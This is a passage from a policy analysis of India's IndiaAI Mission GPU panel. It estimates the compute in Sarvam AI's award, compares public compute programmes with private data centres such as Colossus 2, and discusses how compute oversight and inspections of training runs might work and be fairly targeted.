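The official count of hours is probably much too low, though. The panel's largest known award gave Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s from the vendor Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* gives the period as six months. That makes 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official figure for all 237 projects. The total is plausible because the Rs 2.47 billion bill works out to Rs 138 per GPU-hour, close to the L1 price of about Rs 140 that Business Standard gives for an H100. The orders for Gnani AI and GAN AI add 22 million GPU-hours. Together, the three start-ups could have done 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

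IndiaAI's register lists Rs 13.26 billion of subsidies, which suggests an even larger total. At the average price, that would support 115 million GPU-hours if the government paid the whole bill, or 288 million if it paid 40 per cent. Outlook Business reports that the subsidy covers the full cost for companies building foundation models, but the amount it lists for Sarvam, Rs 987 million, is exactly 40 per cent of the bill. The panel's total could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

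Only a small part of Sarvam's compute allocation may have gone into training its largest model. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for any one token, a design called mixture of experts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Sarvam-105B*. Multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is seven times the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but it needs only about 500,000 GPU-hours, or 3 per cent of the award.

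The other 97 per cent could have gone on Sarvam's smaller model, reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments, or on idle chips. Utilisation may also have been well below 40 per cent. Private compute doesn't affect the comparison because, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company did all the training on the Mission's compute. An overseer with job logs could probably account for most of the gap in an afternoon.

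India's publicly owned machines cover much less than its panel. The 40 supercomputers of the National Supercomputing Mission have a combined rating of 68 petaFLOPS, according to Prokerala. Such ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, in which case the machines are equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100s. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS for a data centre in Delhi. If that rating is for 16-bit numbers, the system would add the equivalent of about 1,100 H100s.

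### The largest private sites

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more computing capacity than any other AI data centre, according to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). Epoch AI, which published the comparison, had projected that the site would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Using every chip on one job, Isambard-AI would need about 53 days to do 10^25 FLOP, while Colossus 2 would need a little over six hours at its projected capacity.

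| Compute | GPU-hours | FLOP | Time Colossus 2 would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Indian project | 39,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2 minutes |
| NAIRR's initial pilot, by CSET's estimate | Mixed chips | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2 hours |
| All 237 Indian projects, official total | 9.3 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8.5 hours |
| Sarvam AI's award | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 16 hours |
| Isambard-AI, every chip for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 43 hours |

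Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Its figures are approximate because Epoch AI works partly from satellite images and building permits, but Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Even if the capacity of Colossus 2 were lower than the estimate by that factor, it would still be more than 140 times that of Isambard-AI. However, a site may not use all its chips for one training run, and Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2.

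India's whole panel has about 38,000 chips. That is half the size of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier puts at 7 per cent of Colossus 2. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's note on its methods, estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if each of its chips matched an H100, the panel would make up only about 0.19 per cent of that total.

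The share of AI training that public compute covers will fall unless public programmes grow very quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months.

### Does the choice of design still matter?

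These figures support a serious objection, which is that the way a government buys compute has almost no effect on the training runs that worry overseers most, because the companies that build the most capable models train them on private machines. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, estimated that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP of training compute. A run of that size would take about 26 days on Colossus 2 and about 14.5 years on Isambard-AI. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google own the largest sites on Epoch AI's list.

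The objection seems right about today's largest training runs, which a government can regulate only by legislating, but it may become less true in Europe. The European Commission has described an AI gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced chips, and a site that size could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The EU will be a customer there, so its contracts could cover some very large runs.

Public programmes also train important models. Sarvam released both of its models under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and reuse them. Nobody can track the copies, so records made during training are among the few that an overseer can hope to get. Sarvam has also replaced one model's weights without changing its name, so an auditor would have to record exactly which version it had tested. The immediate danger is probably small, because the larger model scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis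 Intelligence Index, up from 8 for the company's previous model, and someone with bad intentions would probably start from a stronger open model. But the compute award used to train it was large enough for a run above the systemic-risk threshold.

Governments could use their programmes to test rules and tools before imposing them on anyone else. The experiments on recognising training from telemetry used at most eight GPUs. Isambard-AI's operators could run a job of known type on a thousand chips and check whether the classifiers still worked. Such tests would be less useful for estimating the cost of inspecting the largest sites. Shavit's formula gives about 40 random inspections a year to catch a 10^25 FLOP run on a machine of Isambard-AI's size, and about 8,500 at Colossus 2. Academic users also have little reason to fool an inspector, whereas a company protecting a secret project might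 try hard to do so.

The case for using public compute programmes to train inspectors is stronger, because auditors need to practise on real training runs as well as read proposals. The 20 model projects that India has selected would provide that practice, and their developers would probably answer questions because they depend on the programme.

Terms written for public customers could also spread to private ones, but vendors would probably extend job reporting only if a law required it. A vendor that has built a reporting system for subsidised users could use it for all its customers at little extra cost, and Yotta, which hosted Sarvam's award, plans to buy far more chips than the panel needs. Microsoft extended the Dutch government's privacy terms to its business customers, but those customers wanted them, and few would ask their provider to report on them. If a law did require reporting,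 it could take effect sooner because the system would already exist.

Companies that host the largest training runs also supply some public programmes. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses and also sells cloud time to American researchers through CloudBank. But CloudBank's small federal award gives the government very little leverage over a company of Amazon's size.

### Why is so much of India's panel idle?

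Late in 2025 IndiaAI's portal showed 21,986 of 38,183 chips as assigned, or 57.6 per cent. The Takshashila Institution found fewer in use. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India.

Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described founders and investors who could not get enough chips. Deliveries took three to four months, and the payments company Juspay expected to wait up to six months. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* also describes rising demand for high-performance compute.

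The panel has hardly any strict safety checks, so they cannot explain the idle chips. Takshashila blames ordinary paperwork and the official blamed demand, but other explanations fit at least as well.

Price is unlikely to put off a team that would otherwise pay for its own compute. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gives the July 2025 price of an H100 as Rs 92 an hour, which matches the portal price less the 40 per cent subsidy. But many start-ups pay nothing at first. Rahul Agarwalla, an investor at SenseAI Ventures, told Business Standard that early-stage companies get credits, so they can afford compute in their first year. For these companies, Rs 92 an hour is expensive compared with free compute, even if the free compute ties them to a large cloud provider.

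The type of chip probably matters less, because more than two-thirds of the chips in the panel's first round were H100s. Ashish Taneja of growX ventures also told the newspaper that waiting months for a chip hurts a team far more than using one a generation old.

Some of the unmet demand comes from companies that the panel was not designed to serve. Juspay is probably too old and too large to count as a start-up under the eligibility rules. The robotics company CynLr was waiting for cards it had ordered, but the panel only rents time on machines in data centres. Some of the "idle" chips may not have been available, since vendors had installed only about half of the approved number by mid-2025.

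Waiting times do not clearly show whether delays drive users away. An Indian applicant who needs the committee's approval waits 15 to 40 days, depending on the day of the month, which is less than the delay in buying chips privately. NAIRR can take three months to answer and has still served about 900 teams. Many of those teams are academics with few alternatives, so their willingness to wait is weak evidence of how start-ups would behave.

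A survey of applicants who gave up would help separate these causes, and IndiaAI could easily run one because every applicant logs in. IndiaAI could also check its register for an unusual number of requests just below 5,000 GPU-hours, where review begins. Eight chips for 26 days, for example, come to 4,992 hours, and a 27th day would trigger a review. A cluster just below the threshold would suggest that applicants were avoiding the committee, though it would not show whether they disliked the questions or the delay.

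### When would a user leave?

A user who pays for compute gains from staying in a subsidised programme if

H × (P − S) > K

where H is the number of GPU-hours, P the private price, S the subsidised price, and K the cost to the user of checks and delays. Suppose P is only the panel's average of Rs 115, and S is Rs 69 after the 40 per cent subsidy. The average project of 39,000 hours then saves about Rs 1.8 million, and a project of 5,000 hours saves Rs 230,000.

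Delay can easily cost more than paperwork. If four engineers earning Rs 150,000 a month each (an invented figure) are idle during a 40-day wait, the delay costs Rs 800,000, which is more than the saving on any project smaller than about 17,400 GPU-hours. By contrast, if Sarvam had to pay for an audit at five times the rate NICSI pays for a medium-sized application, the audit would cost less than 1 per cent of the company's listed subsidy.

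Small users are therefore the easiest to drive away, and an overseer has the least reason to check them. The timing of a check matters as much as its strictness. Monthly job reports and later audits delay nobody, and a programme could release the first few thousand hours while it investigated a large applicant's owners.

A developer with something to hide might leave no matter how quick the checks were. Its project would then no longer receive public money, which is a gain, but the overseer would lose the project description and the register entry. Identity records would still exist, because India's cloud companies must keep them on all customers. The developer might even rent the same machines from the same panel vendor at the commercial price, but the government would have no contractual right to the logs.

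### Who would be watched most closely?

Stricter checks on public compute would fall mostly on academics and small firms. A doctoral student using Isambard-AI already leaves job records with the university and has to keep to the project described. The developer of a 10^27 FLOP model estimates its own training compute and reports it under laws that provide for little outside checking. That model's training run uses about 140,000 times as much compute as the 5,000 GPU-hours at which IndiaAI starts to read proposals.

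Part of this difference is defensible. People who receive public money normally account for it, and they can decline it. The largest developers also have legal duties that a student does not. But declining is much easier for a start-up with free cloud credits than for a university group with no other source of compute. The group will probably accept whatever conditions the programme sets, or drop the project. Uptake figures would not show most of this harm, because groups that accept the conditions for lack of an alternative still count as users.

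Governments could reduce the unfairness by basing safety checks on the size of a training run, whoever pays for it. Small public projects would then face only the accounting that any grant requires. Publicly funded runs above 10^25 FLOP would face the same inspection as private ones, so the government would need a law covering private runs too.
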